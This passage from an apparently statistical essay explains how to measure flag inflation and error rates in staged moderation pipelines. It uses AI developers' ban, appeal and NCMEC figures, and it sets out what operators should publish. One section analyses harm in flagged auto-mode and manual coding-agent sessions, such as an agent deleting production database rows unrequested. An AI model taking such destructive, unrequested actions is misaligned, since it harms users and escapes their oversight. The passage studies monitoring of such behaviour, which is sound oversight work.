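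Even with the threshold fixed, the first-stage flag rate changes little when the amount of harm changes. If the base rate doubled to 0.4%, the flag rate would rise only from 6.18% to 6.36%. An increase in f1 from 6% to 6.18% would have the same effect, and an influx of harmless chemistry questions could easily cause that. Between two batches of 100,000 items, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Labelled samples are therefore better for tracking harm over time, and the flag rate is mainly useful for planning the reviewers' workload.

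### Measuring inflation

Measuring flag inflation requires no labels, because only the number of flags matters. Suppose the operator draws 10,000 random items from all traffic and runs the screener on each one twice, once set up as if its flags were final and once as it runs in the pipeline. In the running example, it would flag about 116 items the first time and 618 the second, a 5.3-fold inflation. The operator can do the first run without acting on its flags, so it doesn't affect users.

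The items are the same in both runs, so the interval should take the overlap into account. With n1 and n2 as the numbers of flags in the two runs, and b and c as the numbers of items flagged in only one of them,

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √[(b + c) / (n1 × n2)]

If the only change is a lower threshold, the pipeline flags everything the final setting flags, plus 502 more. The standard error is then 0.084, and the 95% interval for inflation is 4.5 to 6.3.

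Pairing matters most when the effect is small. Suppose adding a sentence about later review to the screener's prompt raises flags from 600 to 660 in 10,000 items, with 580 items flagged both times. The ratio of flag rates is 1.10, with a paired interval of 1.07 to 1.13. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give an interval of 0.99 to 1.22, which couldn't rule out that the sentence had no effect.

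In Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with auto mode's classifier, the classifier made 937 blocks and the testers made 143, with 806 disagreements. The calculation gives a ratio of 6.6, with an interval of 5.6 to 7.6. This ratio isn't an estimate of inflation, because it compares a classifier with people rather than one screener with itself.

If only the threshold changes, the operator can skip the second run and count how many existing flags score above the final-flag threshold. In the example, 1,158 of the 6,178 do, which again gives a ratio of 5.3. If the prompt also differs, this shortcut overstates inflation because it leaves out any items that only the final-flag version would have flagged.

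#### When the screener never ran alone

Many screeners' flags have never been final, so their operators have no final-flag threshold to return to and must choose a benchmark. The choice can change the answer a lot. The table applies four reasonable benchmarks to the running example, assuming that scores follow the bell curves.

| How to set the lone screener's threshold | Flags | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
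| As the operator did before adding a reviewer | 1,158 | 5.3 |
| To minimise total cost, if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false positive | about 600 | about 10 |
| To catch as much harm as the whole pipeline | about 1,780 | about 3.5 |
| To stop as few benign items as the whole pipeline | about 430 | about 14 |

The second benchmark is closest to the definition of inflation, because it reproduces the decision a careful operator would make if flags were final. It requires an explicit ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false flag, and a screener that gives accurate probabilities. An operator who can't settle on a ratio should publish the number of flags at several thresholds so readers can choose their own benchmark. When the screener is a prompted model, the operator also has to write the prompt it would use if nobody checked the flags. For a screener such as OpenAI's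 biology topic classifier, whose flags could never sensibly be final, the operator should report that inflation doesn't apply.

### A worked report of account bans

AI developers now publish enforcement figures, but usually for outcomes rather than for each stage of review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports how many accounts the company banned in the first half of the year, the number of appeals and how many bans it overturned. The earlier figures in the table come from the report's January 2026 edition, its 2025 edition and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

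| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

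An appeal is softening-only review in which the banned users choose the cases.

The overturned bans give a minimum error rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that if each successful appeal corrects a genuine mistake, there are at least as many wrongful decisions as successful appeals, no matter who appeals. At least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, were therefore wrong by Anthropic's own standards. Low participation in appeals makes the true number harder to estimate but doesn't lower this minimum.

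This minimum holds only if the overturned bans are among those counted in the same period. Anthropic doesn't say whether they are, and some bans overturned in early 2026 may date from late 2025. Combining the last two periods reduces this problem and still gives 0.34%. Some users may also have won their appeals because they supplied new information or because Anthropic was lenient, so their bans weren't necessarily mistakes when Anthropic imposed them.

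The appeals give a rough maximum for the share of bans that were wrong. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that users appealed, about 10.6% of all bans, or 1.2 million, were wrong. The true share is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and spammers can open new accounts instead. But some wrongly banned users give up, and reviewers may reject valid appeals. The precision of Anthropic's bans is therefore probably between 89% and 99.6%, with nearly 30 times as many wrong bans at the low end as at the high end.

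Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of successful appeals tripled. A lower threshold could have caused both, since the extra bans would be on more doubtful accounts. So could a faulty new detector or a more lenient appeals team. In August 2025, Anthropic gave only usage policy violations as a reason for bans, but by January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so many of the new bans may have nothing to do with harmful use.

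We can't calculate a base rate of harm from these bans because Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts or the error rates of its detectors. It also doesn't publish how many accounts its classifiers flagged, how many flags staff cleared before a ban, or how many harmful accounts it missed, so we can't calculate the first-stage flag rate, release rate, sensitivity or inflation either.

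We can learn even less from counts of reports to NCMEC. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Its figure for the previous half-year, 5,005, counted pieces of content instead, so the number of reports may not have tripled. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, but the companies have different numbers of users and may search differently, so the higher count doesn't show that abuse is more common on OpenAI's products. Anthropic separates its reports by detection method, including 12,614 from matching files to known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Readers need that breakdown because the two methods are likely to have very different error rates.

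### Harm in sessions that a system had already flagged

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode poses a different problem, because it covers only sessions that the first stage flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, a ratio of 2.6. "Severe" means harm that a model graded at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, such as deleting rows from a production database.

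Those percentages describe the precision of the flags in each mode. The share of all sessions with serious harm is

harm rate = share of flagged sessions with harm × session flag rate / sensitivity of flagging

Anthropic gives only the first of the three terms. The next table shows how the answer changes with hypothetical flag rates, assuming the safety systems catch the same share of harmful sessions in both modes.

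| Manual sessions flagged | Auto mode sessions flagged | Harm rate in manual mode, relative to auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.7 |

Auto mode sessions could well be flagged more often. Anthropic says the mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the safety systems also flag attempts that auto mode blocked, those sessions would be counted in the comparison even though they caused no harm. In both cases, the 2.4% would overstate auto mode's advantage.

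Differences in sensitivity matter just as much. If flag rates were equal but the safety systems caught 90% of harmful manual sessions and 45% of harmful auto mode sessions, the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.3. Users also choose their own mode, and someone working on a production database may prefer manual mode so they can approve each command.

Anthropic doesn't state how many sessions it graded. The 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.7 to 4.2 with 1,000 sessions in each mode, and about 0.9 to 7 with 200. So the data are good evidence of a difference between the modes' flagged sessions only if the samples were fairly large, and on their own they can't show which mode causes less harm. Anthropic could settle that by publishing the flag rate in each mode and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions in the same way. It should also report harm per action, so that long sessions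 don't look worse just because they contain more work.

### What a staged pipeline should publish

Legal reporting duties don't yet fill these gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on content moderation, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT came under the act's strictest tier on August 31. Agarwal and colleagues note that the act requires platforms to publish an accuracy figure and explain how they calculated it, but doesn't define accuracy. It also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so appeal records can't show whether a platform missed its target.

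An outsider could test even the account-ban figures against a target. If Anthropic had promised in advance that no more than 0.3% of its bans would be wrong, the 42,000 overturned bans would show that it had missed that target, unless at least 19% of them weren't mistakes. The number of successful appeals can only grow, so an outsider could sometimes tell that the target had been missed before all the appeals had arrived.

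The counts of actions that OpenAI and Anthropic publish under the EU Digital Services Act cannot serve as counts of flagged items. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts two actions when it both removes a piece of content and closes the account, and it records warnings as suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the act.

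The table lists the minimum figures an outsider would need to make the corrections, with values from the running example. An operator can publish all of them without revealing the threshold or the screener's prompt, which attackers could use.

| Figure to publish | Running example | What it allows readers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Items screened, with a definition of one item | 100,000 | Every rate that follows |
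| Items the screener flagged, before any review | 6,178 | First-stage flag rate |
| Flags reviewed, upheld and released | 6,178, 470 and 5,708 | Release rate and reviewers' workload |
| Blind labels on a random sample of flags | 12 harmful out of 400 | Flag precision |
| Reviewer's verdicts on labelled flags | Upheld 45 of 50 harmful and 20 of 400 benign | Reviewer's error rates |
| Labels on unflagged items, with each item's chance of selection | 2 harmful out of 5,000, each with a 1 in 5 chance | Misses, sensitivity and base rate |
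| Successful appeals and confirmed reports of misses, by date of the original decision | 6 confirmed misses | Minimum numbers of errors |
| Flags on the same random items with final and reviewable flags | 116 and 618 out of 10,000, with 116 in common | Flag inflation and its interval |
| Dates of changes to the threshold, prompt, model or policy | Lower threshold from the day the reviewer started | Which periods are comparable |
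| Error target set in advance | At most 0.4% of benign items stopped | Whether the pipeline met its target |
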